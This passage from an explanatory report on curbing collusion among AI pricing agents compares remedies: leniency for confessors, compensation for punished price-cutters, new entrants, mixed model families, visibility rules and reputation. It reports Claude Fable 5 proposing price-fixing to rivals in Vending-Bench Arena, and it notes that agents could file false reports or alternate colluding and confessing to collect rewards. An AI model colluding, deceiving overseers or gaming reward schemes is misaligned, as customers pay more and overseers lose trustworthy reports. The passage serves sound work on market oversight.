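Leniency for those who confess gives members of a cartel a reason to report it. In 2016, the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion, but MAN, which had revealed the cartel, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. Idowu and colleagues suggest similar protection for the first agent to report collusion, and separate agents that earn rewards for detecting it. Agents might make false reports, or take turns colluding and confessing to collect the reward. An agent that has learned to charge a high price may also fail to recognize this as collusion, and so not report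 it.

Banerjee's 2023 proposal doesn't require a confession. If a seller cuts its price and its rivals cut theirs to punish it, the platform makes up the seller's lost revenue. Sellers that expect this have no reason to fear retaliation, so they should compete from the start, and the platform should never have to pay. The rule would be less useful against spontaneous coupling, which doesn't depend on fear of punishment.

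New sellers can disrupt existing collusion. Idowu and colleagues give the example of the French mobile phone market, where three operators avoided offering low-cost plans until a fourth, Free Mobile, entered in 2012. The three then launched cheap brands of their own. Calvano and colleagues found that random entry also weakened collusion among Q-learning sellers.

Mixing models from different developers might also help, because similar models are more likely to settle on the same high price. Keppo and colleagues found less collusion among language-model agents when there were more of them and their algorithms varied, according to Idowu and colleagues. But a mixed group can also include a model that organises the others to collude. In Vending-Bench Arena, Claude Fable 5 proposed price-fixing to two rivals that made no such proposals themselves.

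These measures have very different amounts of evidence behind them.

| Measure | Evidence with AI agents |
|---|---|
| Steering customers to price-cutters | Theory and simulated Q-learning sellers |
| Penalties for high prices | Simulated Q-learning sellers |
| Removing tools, memory or market access | Proposal only |
| Compensating a price-cutter for retaliation | Theoretical proposal |
| Rewards for reporting collusion | Proposal only |
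| Entry of new sellers | Simulated Q-learning sellers |
| Mixing model families | Simulated language-model sellers |

### When the same rule supports both

Repeated play lets harvesters punish a neighbour that strips the trees, and it lets sellers punish a rival that lowers its price. Both threats depend on the same calculation, so making agents more or less patient can't encourage cooperation without also encouraging collusion. The cases differ in who is affected, because harvesters who hold back preserve their own orchard, while sellers do so at the expense of their customers, who are charged more.

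A designer can sometimes choose which agents meet repeatedly. Letting a buyer return to the same seller may encourage honest dealing, because the buyer can punish bad service by leaving. But when the same sellers keep competing, they have a chance to keep prices high. A platform could therefore let buyers return to sellers they trust while changing which sellers compete with each other. Re-pairing sellers lowered prices in the simulation by Arslan and colleagues.

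The effect of making actions visible depends on who can see them and what they can do in response. Harvesters need to know who took too much. When Perrault and Wilder told models that others would see their choices, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 became more generous. But between competing sellers, generosity may mean not undercutting each other's prices. The European Commission made container shipping companies stop publishing price increases they weren't committed to, because rivals could use the announcements as signals.

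Idowu and colleagues suggest giving agents only delayed or combined information about their rivals. An overseer could still keep the full record. But customers need to see current prices, and sellers can usually read the same public list. Hiding prices also may not be enough. In Arslan and colleagues' study, sellers that kept facing the same rival reached high prices even when they couldn't see what it charged.

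The effect of reputation depends on who keeps the record and what counts as good behaviour. Sellers have a reason to serve buyers honestly when buyers rate them on whether goods arrive as promised, but they have a reason to collude when other sellers keep track of who has undercut whom. Idowu and colleagues suggest that a platform could give each agent a trust score for following the platform's rules and offer fewer valuable deals to agents with low scores. All these systems are weaker when agents can easily get new identities, because an agent with a bad record can start again.

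Contracts and mediators can support a price floor as easily as a payment for cleaning, but an overseer can inspect them. A platform that enforces contracts can read them first and refuse those that harm customers. When sellers collude implicitly, there is no contract to read, so the platform has to test their behavior instead.
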